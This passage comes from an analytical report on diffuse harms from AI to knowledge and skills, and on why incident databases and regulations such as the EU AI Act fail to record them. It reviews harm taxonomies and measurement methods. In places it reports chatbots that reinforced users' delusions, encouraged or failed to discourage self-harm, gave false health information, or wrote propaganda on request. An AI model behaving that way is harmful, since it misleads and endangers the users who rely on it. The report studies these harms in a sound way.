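Most of the incidents in these databases hurt people who had not used the AI system themselves, such as the subject of a deepfake. Slow harms, including weaker critical thinking, rarely reach the databases and may fall mainly on users. Li and colleagues accept that counting these harms could change the balance between users and non-users.

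Li and colleagues added one harm that they had not found in any earlier taxonomy, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". One example is the flood of poor AI-written stories that led several magazines to close their online submission portals. The definition also mentions job application portals, but it covers only the work of sorting through submissions, not the information lost when good and bad ones look alike.

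Researchers' lists and incident records also emphasise different risks. Rao and colleagues compared the MIT repository with the AI Incident Database and with risks that developers described in their model documentation. Researchers wrote a lot about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, but these risks together accounted for fewer than 15% of recorded incidents. The comparison doesn't show whether researchers worry too much about these risks or news reports capture them poorly.

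### Epistemic injustice

Philosophers have built more detailed schemes for harms to knowledge. Many start from Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a knower. She describes two main kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads people to disbelieve a speaker, as when officials in Flint, Michigan, dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water that turned out to contain lead. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience, as when women were sexually harassed before there was a term for it.

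Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, divide each kind in two.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Does it need a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial | A model repeats prejudiced views from its training data | ChatGPT wrote propaganda denying abuses against Uyghurs when asked to | Not by definition, but the main examples contain one |
| Manipulative testimonial | People use AI, or the existence of AI, to discredit others | A candidate for Congress called the video of George Floyd's murder a deepfake | Yes |
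| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents experiences it has no framework for understanding | Midjourney drew Aztec warriors smiling alongside Spanish conquistadors | No false statement, but a misleading picture |
| Hermeneutical access | Some groups get less information, or worse | African American users had to change how they spoke to control voice assistants | No |

Access injustice is the clearest case of harm without falsehood, but one of Kay and colleagues' examples of it does involve falsehood. GPT-3.5 reported different death tolls for the same airstrikes depending on the language of the question, so at least one of its answers was wrong. A chatbot that gave full answers in English and short, accurate ones in Kurdish would be a better example.

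The scheme was designed to classify harm to marginalised groups, and it covers an unfairness that general lists can miss. This focus is also its main limitation for this report. If every programmer in a rich country stopped contributing to public forums, for example, everyone might know less without any group suffering one of the four kinds of injustice.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", the gradual loss of a culture's ways of understanding the world as people come to rely on models that reflect Western ones. His example is *okra*, the concept the Akan people of West Africa use for what gives life to the body. ChatGPT can define the word, but Mollema found in July 2025 that it did not use it when he asked what gives life to the body. An answer based on Western biology need not be false, and an Akan reader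 might learn something from it. The harm would come if millions of such answers led people to stop using their own concept.

Mollema has shown that the chatbot's default answer leaves the concept out, but has not shown that anyone has stopped using it. An English biology textbook would leave it out too. To establish erasure, researchers would need to compare how people use such concepts with how they would have used them without chatbots.

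His taxonomy also includes two broader ideas that suit the harms in this report because neither requires a false statement. Keith Harris's "epistemic domination" is a relationship in which one party can control what evidence another sees, as with the chatbot that shows only the five facts in favour of a diet. Martin Miragoli's "zetetic injustice" is damage to someone's ability to inquire, for instance when a system treats information as relevant merely because it is common. But Mollema classes both as injustices, so they apply only if somebody has been wronged. Harris accepts that domination can be harmless, as when parents control what a young child learns.

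Mollema gives each category only one parent, which keeps the scheme simple and avoids overlap. He concedes that some uses of AI may warrant several labels.

### Threats to norms and incentives

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, starts from habits of reasoning instead of injustice. Hila calls knowledge "reflective" when a person can give good reasons for a true belief, and describes four threats to it:

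- **Erosion of epistemic norms**: people stop gathering evidence and trying to understand what they believe.
- **Erosion of learning incentives**: people see less point in mastering a subject.
- **Diffusion of ignorance**: a population knows less, including about its own work.
- **Transmission of error**: mistakes spread through organisations whose members can no longer catch them.

Only the last of these requires anything false. The others can begin with reliable answers, so this is the best match for the student who stops checking her chatbot.

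The four threats look more like stages of one process than separate types of harm. If a junior accountant never learns to audit a company because software does it, and then misses a serious error ten years later, all four labels could apply. Someone who had to choose one label would probably pick transmission of error, because the error is the part people notice.

Hila argues for these threats but doesn't measure them. The trials comparing learning with and without AI provide mixed evidence for the second. A change in norms across a whole profession would be much harder to demonstrate.

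### Harms that accumulate

None of the lists so far has a separate category for harms that are small for each person but large in total. *The AI Risk Spectrum* comes closest. It sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend) and systemic risks, which arise when AI interacts with society in ways nobody planned. It divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, a distinction it traces to researchers including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-developed the scheme of generative injustice.

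A decisive failure happens quickly after a clear trigger. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to each other's sales, and the stock market lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. An accumulative failure builds up from many decisions, without a clear trigger. For example, a newspaper might adopt AI to cut costs, a platform might filter posts automatically, and a university might use AI to publish faster. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they may make it too hard for most people to verify what they read.

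*The AI Risk Spectrum* calls these harms "epistemic erosion". The cause it describes requires neither a liar nor a faulty system, so it fits diffuse harms very well. Its description of the harm is narrower, mainly that synthetic content makes fact hard to tell from fiction. This covers doubt about recordings better than it covers students who learn less from accurate answers.

Severity is also hard to judge for such harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area. Taken literally, this definition would include a chatbot that made 900 million people very slightly worse at checking facts. The same work reproduces a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that avoids this problem by rating the number of people affected separately from how badly each is affected. Most diffuse harms would begin in the grid's cell for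 global but imperceptible effects. They could move to a more severe cell as they accumulated, and a one-time rating would not show this change.

### One case in four schemes

The hiring manager's letters are a good test of these taxonomies because they involve almost none of the features used to identify harms, such as a false statement or a faulty system.

| Scheme | Nearest label | How well it fits |
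|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, by type | 4.3 (fraud and manipulation) or 6.3 (devaluation of human effort) | Forced |
| Li and colleagues | Overburdened ecosystems | Clear for the extra reading, but not for the lost information |
| Kay and colleagues | None | No fit, unless the change disadvantages a particular group |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Accumulative systemic risk | Clear for the cause, but forced for the type of harm |

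Suppose a job applicant uses AI to write a truthful cover letter. Category 4.3 of the MIT AI Risk Repository includes using AI to "gain a personal advantage over others such as through cheating". The applicant does want an advantage, but a truthful letter isn't cheating unless the employer has banned AI. Category 6.3 mentions "reduced appreciation for human skills", but the hiring manager values skill as much as ever and can't tell which applicants have it.

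Li and colleagues' list of causes fits this case better than their list of harms. One cause, which they found in 80 incidents, is "undisclosed or unwelcome use", meaning the use of AI where people expected human skill, labour or creativity. This describes most of these applicants. It would no longer apply if employers came to expect AI-written letters, even though the letters would be just as uninformative.

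The case fits a category in Kay and colleagues' scheme only through its consequences. If the manager stopped relying on letters and began to trust applicants less because of their nationality, the manager, not the chatbot, would be committing testimonial injustice in Fricker's original sense.

The label from Li and colleagues is the most specific, but it depends on how many letters arrive, not how informative they are. If an employer capped the number of applications, she would have no extra reading to do, but she would still learn almost nothing about each writer from the letter. None of the four schemes has a category for that loss of information.

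## How incident databases make a record, and where these harms drop out

Someone has to report a harm before anyone can categorize it. The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) modeled it on aviation because investigators there have recorded accidents and near misses for decades. According to AIID's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, such records have helped cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970.

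A plane crash has a time, a place and a list of passengers, but nobody could name the day when employers stopped learning much from application letters.

### From a faulty court filing to a record

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case that reportedly contained AI-generated legal errors. The AIID lists it as Incident 1558. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use the case to illustrate several of their rules. A record like this takes shape in six steps:

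1. Someone submits a source, usually a news article, with its author, date and full text. Court papers and regulators' notices also count.
2. An editor asks five questions. Was there a specific event? Was an identifiable AI system involved? Did the system help cause the event? Did the event do harm, or nearly do harm? Is the evidence adequate?
3. The editor looks for an existing record. A second article about the same motion, or a later court sanction, joins that record and does not start a new one.
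4. The editor chooses a date. For the motion it is 9 April, the day the firm filed it.
5. The editor writes a neutral title and a description of about 500 characters, with words such as "reportedly" for anything unproven.
6. The editor names the developer of the AI system, the deployer who used it, the harmed parties and the system itself. Here the deployer is the law firm, and the harmed parties can include the court and both sides of the case. If a firm has not disclosed its tool, editors must not guess the developer, even from the firm's client list.

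Reports that fail the five questions can still enter the database as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this second tier because so many of these reports had accumulated in the review queue. The AIID defines an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". One early issue was a news story about the risks deepfakes pose to internet relationships. Editors had rejected it as an incident because it lacked a specific example.

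Most diffuse harms would also be classed as issues. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events is an issue until someone can identify the incidents behind it. Rismanchian and colleagues' study of mathematics homework would therefore be in the same tier as theoretical attacks that nobody has carried out. That is an odd classification for a loss that researchers have already measured, but no one will ever trace the loss to particular incidents.

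### What a diffuse harm lacks

| What a record needs | The faulty motion | Letters that all read equally well | A student who stops checking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | 9 April 2026 | None | None |
| A responsible system | The firm's drafting tool | Many different chatbots | The chatbot she uses |
| A victim who knows | The court and the parties | The employer, perhaps, but not the applicants who lose out | Probably not |
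| A causal link | The errors came from AI | Clear for all the letters together, but not for any one | Hard to show for any one mistake |
| A news story | Yes | Only stories about the general trend | No |

The missing date is the easiest of these problems to solve. When editors can't date an event, they may use the day the harm first occurred. If that is unknown, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, and if neither is available, the article's publication date.

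A case can also be recorded when its developer is unknown, because editors can enter a general class such as "chatbot developers" or "generative AI developers". According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which analyses the AIID's records, the developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents.

The causal link is much harder to establish. Atherton and McGregor suggest asking, as a practical test, whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The test works well for the motion but badly for harms with many small causes.

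In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the chance that a tailored letter came from a strong applicant fell from 80% to 51% because of chatbots. The employer had 185 letters, 90 of them from weak applicants. If one weak applicant had not used a chatbot, the employer would have had 184 letters, and the chance would have been 51.6% instead of 51.4%. An editor who applied the test to that letter would conclude that the harm would have happened anyway, and would reach the same conclusion about every other letter.

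The homework study raises a different difficulty. Rismanchian and colleagues' estimate implies that a student who once got 60 of 100 word problems right under supervision would now get about 53, making 47 mistakes instead of 40. If AI made her miss seven problems she would otherwise have solved, and solve none she would otherwise have missed, then 40 of the 47 mistakes, or 85%, would have happened without it. An editor who asked whether each mistake would probably have happened anyway would answer yes all 47 times and record nothing, although AI had caused seven of the mistakes. Courts face the same difficulty when a chemical makes a common disease slightly more common.

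People also have to know they have lost something before they can complain. An able applicant who loses a job because her letter no longer stands out receives the same rejection as the other unsuccessful applicants, and a student whose answers are all correct has nothing to report.

Some harms to knowledge have the basic details of an incident but no news story about them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude, amounting to about 720 cases in one week. Some may be classification errors, but each has a date, a known system and a user. By comparison, the AIID added 148 entries for AI harms of every kind between May and July 2026.

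Delusions involving chatbots do reach the database when they end in violence, a suicide attempt or a lawsuit. Incident 1569, for example, concerns an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he tried to kill himself. If someone just goes on believing, wrongly, that he has made a great mathematical discovery, newspapers are unlikely to report it.

The collection has depended on the news from the start. Its early compilers searched Google and opened promising links from the first three pages of results. They left out some that were hypothetical, academic or harmless, though most diffuse harms come to light in academic studies.

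Companies could fill some of the gap, since they hold the conversation logs. The AIID has tried to supplement news reports with disclosures from developers and deployers, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few official responses. That study covered 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five per incident.

### Broad records that got in anyway

The AIID's editors may depart from their rules, and some records describe no single event. Incident 339 is about students who used text generators for assignments and exams. Incident 674 is about manipulated media in the 2024 elections. According to the record's title, this media eroded trust in more than 50 countries.

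Incident 1253, on mental health crises among ChatGPT users, is based on OpenAI's estimate, recounted by Atherton, that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a company published a similar estimate for lost skills or distorted beliefs, it could presumably enter the database in the same way.

But a single entry is a poor measure of a harm this large. The record of eroded trust in 50 countries counts as one entry, the same as the record of one law firm's motion. An editor who tried to split the broader record would have to decide whether to make an entry for each country, election or voter.

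*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) discusses this kind of problem more generally, based on a review of more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies that others had applied to them. The review found that some patterns of incidents are structurally ambiguous, which makes them hard to index, and that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable. Better reporting would help when facts are missing, but it can't settle where a diffuse harm begins and ends.

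### Would another definition let them in?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor of AI incidents, and the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report "serious incidents" to the authorities.

| Scheme | What counts as an incident | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Editors, from public sources |
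| OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Software, from news articles |
| EU AI Act (serious incidents only) | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The company that provides the system |

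The OECD's wording suits diffuse harms best. A "circumstance" need not happen on a particular day, and the decline of a public forum such as Stack Overflow could count as harm to a community. But the OECD's monitor draws on news articles, so harms that no journalist has covered are missing from it, as they are from the AIID.

The EU's list leaves out harm to communities. The closest item is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a hiring tool that discriminates against women. It does not cover an employer who can't learn anything from two hundred truthful letters, or a student who forgets how to check a claim.

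The Act's main reporting duty, in Article 73, applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many tools for hiring, education and policing. A provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

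Most everyday uses of a chatbot are not high-risk. But since August 2025 the Act has also required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. These companies are best placed to notice a slow change in what their users can do, but under the Act's definition of "serious" they have no reason to report it.

### A harmed party called "epistemic integrity"

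The AIID's field for harmed parties can include interests, such as "privacy" or "epistemic integrity", as well as people. Editors are to enter "epistemic integrity" when an incident makes it substantially harder for "a bounded audience, institution, or process" to find things out, check them or draw sound conclusions.

That is close to the ordinary meaning of epistemic harm, and it does not require a falsehood. The employer's hiring process is bounded, so the label could apply to her if the case ever became a record. The word "bounded" makes the label harder to apply to doubt that spreads through a whole population.

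In a roundup posted in November 2025 and updated in March 2026, Atherton, the database's lead editor, explained why he uses the label. He argued that once deepfake scams circulate through ordinary advertisements and feeds like everything else, deception starts to feel like part of the infrastructure. He and his colleagues had therefore begun to track harms that "alter the conditions under which people interpret what they see".

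In May 2026 Atherton gave the example of fake medical endorsements, in which scammers use a real doctor's face to sell a cream or a weight-loss patch. The scam takes the buyer's money, and it may also make real doctors less credible to people who never buy anything. The label is a sensible way to note this diffuse harm, but there still has to be a fake before there is a record.

The AI Incident Database lists all seven incidents in the table below as harming epistemic integrity. The first four have the most news reports of any incident with that label on the database's *Epistemic integrity* page.

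| Incident | News reports | What was fake or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake nudes of pupils at a New Jersey high school (597) | 57 | Images |
| North Korean IT workers hired under false identities (1118) | 41 | Identities, CVs and photographs |
| A pro-Russian network of more than 160 fake news sites (701) | 36 | News stories |
| Sexualised images that Grok made from real people's photographs (1329) | 29 | Images |
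| Students' use of text generators for assignments (339) | 15 | Who did the work |
| New York City's ratings of its teachers (9) | 6 | Whether the ratings were sound |
| Dartmouth medical students accused of cheating (302) | 1 | What software logs could prove |

The four most-reported incidents all involve fabricated material, but not all are good examples of deception. Users asked Grok in public replies for the sexualised images, so many viewers must have known that the images were fake. The images mainly harmed the people pictured, whether or not anyone believed they were real.

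The last three cases fit the definition better. New York released disputed estimates of how much individual teachers had contributed to their pupils' results, and Dartmouth's medical school reportedly relied on activity logs from its teaching software to accuse students of cheating. In both cases, people disputed whether an institution could know what it claimed to know, but neither involved generative AI. Only Incident 339 comes close to the harms that arise when a chatbot's output is accurate, since a teacher who receives a good essay from every student can't tell who has learned the material.

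Clerical errors complicate any count of these incidents. The AI Incident Database has a duplicate page, misspelt *Epsitemic integrity*, with two incidents, both deepfakes. One also carries the correct label, but a search for the correct spelling would miss the other, a fake investment video with a Thai news presenter. A few entries are in the wrong field. Incident 1704, about police stops prompted by a number-plate camera, lists "epistemic integrity" as the system's developer.

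Similar labels overlap as well. The AI Incident Database's "democratic integrity" page shares at least three incidents with its "epistemic integrity" page: Turkey's 2023 election, deepfakes before Pakistan's 2024 election, and the Pravda network, which publishes pro-Kremlin falsehoods that chatbots repeat. The Pravda case also appears under "journalistic integrity", so adding up the three pages would count it three times. The database also has labels for information integrity, academic integrity and media integrity. Editors can merge duplicates using detailed instructions from Atherton and McGregor, but until they do, any total for epistemic harm would be unreliable.

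### What the 2026 roundups count

Atherton sorted the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten groups.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, press and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual deepfakes and related abuse | 12 |
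| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Policing, civil rights and public decisions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

None of these groups is specifically for harms to knowledge, though several include such harms. The political entries include cases in which chatbots misidentified the authentic photograph of the graves at Minab and the genuine video of Netanyahu. The privacy group includes cases in which people had to take time to check or correct fakes. In Daejeon, South Korea, an apparently AI-generated picture misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf.

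The counts partly measure where editors looked. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, read the local coverage and worked backwards to find older cases. Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. If the counts measured frequency, Kosovo would have had more AI-made political manipulation than the rest of the world combined. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as evidence of frequency.

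Atherton had good reason to search for these cases, since they had received little attention abroad. But his search also shows how much the AI Incident Database depends on one person. The database's *About* page credits him with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

A similar search for diffuse harms would probably not produce such a cluster. In Kosovo, local journalists had already described particular videos, and Atherton only had to find their articles. An editor who searched for homogenisation or lost skills would mostly find academic studies, which the rules class as issues.

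The editors do sometimes record damage to public trust. The AIID generally leaves out political satire, but Atherton includes cases in which manipulated material, especially from an official source, makes it harder to tell real evidence from altered evidence and could plausibly erode trust. One is an arrest photograph, altered to show a protester crying, that the White House allegedly shared. This record, too, depends on a particular picture, and nobody has measured the picture's effect on trust.

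### One study, two labels

The OECD's monitor holds about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The OECD defines a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Software applies these definitions to news articles and writes a short explanation of each decision.

In September 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test in which leading chatbots gave false information in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year before. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* classes the study as an incident, on the grounds that false information was already harming communities. It lists 19 news reports about the study and labels 18 of them as incidents. It labels the other, from a newspaper in El Salvador, as a hazard because that report did not document "a specific realized incident causing harm".

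Eighteen of the 19 agree, but the one that differs has the better argument. NewsGuard's test measured how often chatbots gave false answers, not how often anyone believed them, and the AIID's current rules would normally exclude errors that never leave a test. However, the AIID's human editors have sometimes accepted such results too. Incident 734 is based on a finding that leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 33% of cases.

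False answers are easy to assess because a tester can count them. Suppose a study found instead that 35% of answers left out one side of a dispute but made no false statement. The software would have to assess both whether the omissions mattered and whether they harmed anyone, and its labels would probably vary more.

### Sorting the records afterwards

Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify the AIID's reports by type and cause, and to rate how severe the harm was in ten categories. This could identify epistemic harms that the original editors did not mention, such as lost trust in a case filed as fraud. But the classifier reads only reports already in the database, so it can't find harms that were never recorded there.

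Even if a diffuse harm reached the database, its severity would be hard to rate. A slight loss of skill among millions of students could be rated minor or serious, depending on whether the rater judged the effect on one student or on all of them.

### Why the rules are strict

A database that accepted every plausible harm would soon be useless. If editors entered every conversation that showed signs of a distorted belief, a one-week sample from one company would add nearly five times as many records as the AIID added in three months. If they instead recorded each worrying trend as an incident, they would have to decide which forecasts to believe.

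Strict rules also protect people from unsupported accusations. A record can name a company as the alleged cause of a harm, so it is reasonable to require an event and a source. Atherton and McGregor are equally strict about service outages. Even if thousands of users lose access to a chatbot for an hour, the outage does not count as an incident without a documented consequence.

They also write that wealthy countries, well-known companies and spectacular events are probably overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations or in routine administration may be underrepresented. They say that a lack of records is no evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents, and they advise against calculating safety rates from the counts without knowing how much people use the systems.

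How much we can infer from the absence of a database entry depends on how likely the harm was to be recorded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that robotaxis in a city have caused a serious crash. If such a crash had a 90% chance of reaching the database, and she finds no entry, her estimate should fall to about 9%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots have made students in the city worse at checking claims. If such a decline had a 2% chance of producing an entry, finding none should lower her estimate to about 49.5%.

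The database's defenders are therefore right that a missing entry doesn't mean there was no harm. But anyone who uses the totals to set priorities will give no weight to harms without entries. A regulator who divided her budget in proportion to the 148 entries from May to July would spend 18% of it on scams, 12% on vehicles and robots, and nothing on students' ability to check claims, whether or not it was declining.

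## Ways to measure harm that has no single incident

Air pollution kills by making common illnesses such as heart disease slightly more frequent, so nobody can list its harms by date, place and victim, as police can with car crashes. Researchers instead estimate its death toll from how much polluted air people breathe (the exposure), how much each extra amount raises the risk (the dose-response relation), and how often similar people die where the air is cleaner (the comparison population).

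Suppose 8,000 people a year would die in a city if its air were clean, and each unit of pollution raises that figure by 1%. At five units, 8,400 people die, so pollution accounts for 400 of the deaths, though doctors could not identify which ones.

The same approach could work for harms to knowledge. To find out whether chatbots weaken students' ability to check claims, researchers would need to know how much students use them, how that ability changes with use, and how well similar students who don't use them can check claims.

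### An effect too small to see in one person

Suppose students catch an average of 60% of the errors planted in a set of texts, and a year of using a chatbot lowers this to 58%. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-point loss in one student would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between students. Researchers could look for the average loss by randomly choosing which students get a chatbot, then comparing the two groups' test scores.

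| Students in each group | 95% margin of error on the difference | Would a two-point loss show? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.5 points | No |
| 1,000 | ±1.8 points | Barely |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | Yes |

With 10,000 students in each group, the researchers could measure the loss quite well without identifying any student who had suffered it. The total may also be large. If a million students each come across 50 errors a year, a two-point drop means they miss a million more errors a year.

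A larger sample reduces only random error. If researchers compared students who chose to use chatbots with students who didn't, and the users were weaker to begin with, testing more students would make the estimate more precise without correcting for that initial difference.

### Telling more harm from more use

Recorded AI incidents can increase because AI systems do more harm per use, because people use them more, or because journalists report a larger share of the harm. If reports rise from 10 to 60 while use triples and the reported share doubles, the systems do no more harm per use than before.

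Press coverage can distort comparisons between industries too. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found that the OECD's monitor listed 600 incidents affecting American workers, with 6,744 news reports, concentrated in arts and entertainment. Ledford points out that some stories, such as the Hollywood strikes, got heavy coverage regardless of how much harm workers in the industry faced.

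Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to separate the three causes. Their team includes Sean McGregor, co-author of the AI Incident Database's guide. The method has three steps:

1. The analyst asks a precise question in a fixed form: among certain people or conversations that are exposed to a risk, how many harmful events happen in a given period?
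2. She estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of indirect sources, then expert judgment. If the plausible range is more than a hundredfold, or the experts can't agree, she gives no estimate.
3. She compares how fast the two have grown. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, the risk is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, it is "mitigating". Risks with falling exposure are "concentrating" or "receding", depending on whether harm per exposure is rising or falling.

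News reports give only a minimum estimate of harm. Comparing two periods cancels out any bias that is the same in both, but press interest in AI has changed.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
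| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, so the risk is classed as "mitigating". Given the uncertainty in the estimates, there is a 59% chance that this label is correct, a 32% chance that the trend can't be classified, and a 10% chance that it is escalating.

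Adjusting for exposure took a lot of guesswork even here. Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled up to include other chatbots using shares of web traffic, and estimated how many users were American. They then applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of these four inputs were 20% too high, the result would be about twice the true number.

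Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad conversations by multiplying the total number of conversations by a failure rate derived from OpenAI's figures for its models. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes entirely from those figures, which they applied to every company's chatbot. OpenAI had also measured its models on "challenging" conversations, so the true failure rate in ordinary ones may be lower.

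The framework can handle harms that nobody reports only if somebody measures them another way. Mengesha and colleagues say that harms too diffuse or private for people to report require surveys of how common they are and data from AI companies. They list six hurdles a harm must clear to enter a database, from somebody detecting it to the database accepting the report. A harm with a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle would reach the database 1.6% of the time, and one with a 10% chance at each would reach it one time in a million.

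The question used by Mengesha and colleagues also lacks a comparison. They modelled its form on one that doctors use, which asks about a patient, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. The omission matters little for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because a reader can recognise the harm in the conversation. But nobody can count the students who have become worse at checking claims without knowing how well they would otherwise have done. Mengesha and colleagues do say that a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents.

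### Health advice that leaves no record

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had consulted ChatGPT only after days of treatment and could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what it had told him.

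DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, and a drug's side effects go into official reports. Only the company and the user can see a conversation with a commercial chatbot, and a fluent wrong answer gives the user no reason to complain. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may never connect that conversation with a late diagnosis.

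DeVerna and colleagues make three main proposals for bringing such harm to light:

- Users should have a right to their own health conversations, so that they can show them to a doctor.
- Somebody should collect and investigate reports of harmful conversations, as regulators do with the side effects of drugs. AI companies should contribute the conversations that their own systems flag.
- Independent researchers should have continuing access to the systems people actually use, in every language those systems serve.

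They don't expect companies to report problems when doing so is against their interests. They also warn that a legal right of access may not be enough, since the largest online platforms have shared far less with researchers than EU law already requires.

DeVerna and colleagues are right that outsiders can't count such cases, but "no record" is a little too strong. ChatGPT users can normally reopen old conversations, and a medical journal published the bromide case.

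A reporting system would work best for unusual harms. Ten reports of bromide poisoning linked to chatbots would stand out because the condition is now so rare, whereas ten more late diagnoses would not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Reporting won't help when those people can't detect the harm either.

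Users who do notice a harm may be unable to get the company to address it. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions said they had tried to report harmful experiences to the companies and were met with deflection, blame or silence.

### What each method would find

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Changes in what people believe, trust or can do | Why they changed, and whatever people don't notice |
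| Audits of answers | Errors, omissions and slant | Whether anyone reads or believes the answers |
| Usage logs | What people ask and what answers they get | What they would have done without the chatbot |
| Randomly withdrawing the tool | Its effect on the people who use it | Effects on users and non-users alike |
| Database entries for continuing conditions | That researchers have found a harm | Its size, unless somebody has measured it |

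Surveys are cheap to repeat, but people can't report what they haven't noticed. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of music-streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined the streaming service Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their own playlists. A survey about knowledge would therefore work better if it gave people the same error-spotting test every year instead of asking whether they still check things.

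Audits have the opposite weakness, since they examine the answers but not the people who read them. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots health questions on topics prone to misinformation. Two experts rated 49.6% of the replies as problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the researchers accept that their deliberately adversarial questions may have overstated the problem. The results came out 14 months after the test, by which time many people were using newer models.

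A bad answer causes harm only if someone does worse because of it. KFF's *Companies expand AI health offerings even as accuracy questions remain* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people tried to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. Those who used earlier chatbots did no better than a control group that used their own resources, such as online searches. An audit of the chatbots' answers would have counted their mistakes, but it wouldn't have shown how often people make mistakes without a chatbot.

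Usage logs come closest to measuring exposure. OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to KFF's *AI health tools raise safety concerns*. This is a useful denominator, but outsiders have it only because OpenAI chose to publish it, and they have no matching count of the people who got a misleading answer. Wider access to the logs would help if it protected users' privacy, but even complete logs wouldn't record what happens after the user closes the chat.

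Researchers could learn what a tool does to people who already rely on it by taking it away from a random half of them for a few months and then testing everyone. Some would switch to another chatbot, and a test in the first week might measure annoyance more than skill. A harder problem is that some harms also affect people without the tool. If chatbots have reduced the number of new answers on a programming forum, both halves search the same forum, and comparing them shows no difference. Researchers have to study such harms by comparing whole schools, companies or countries, much as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with forums in countries where ChatGPT was hard to use.

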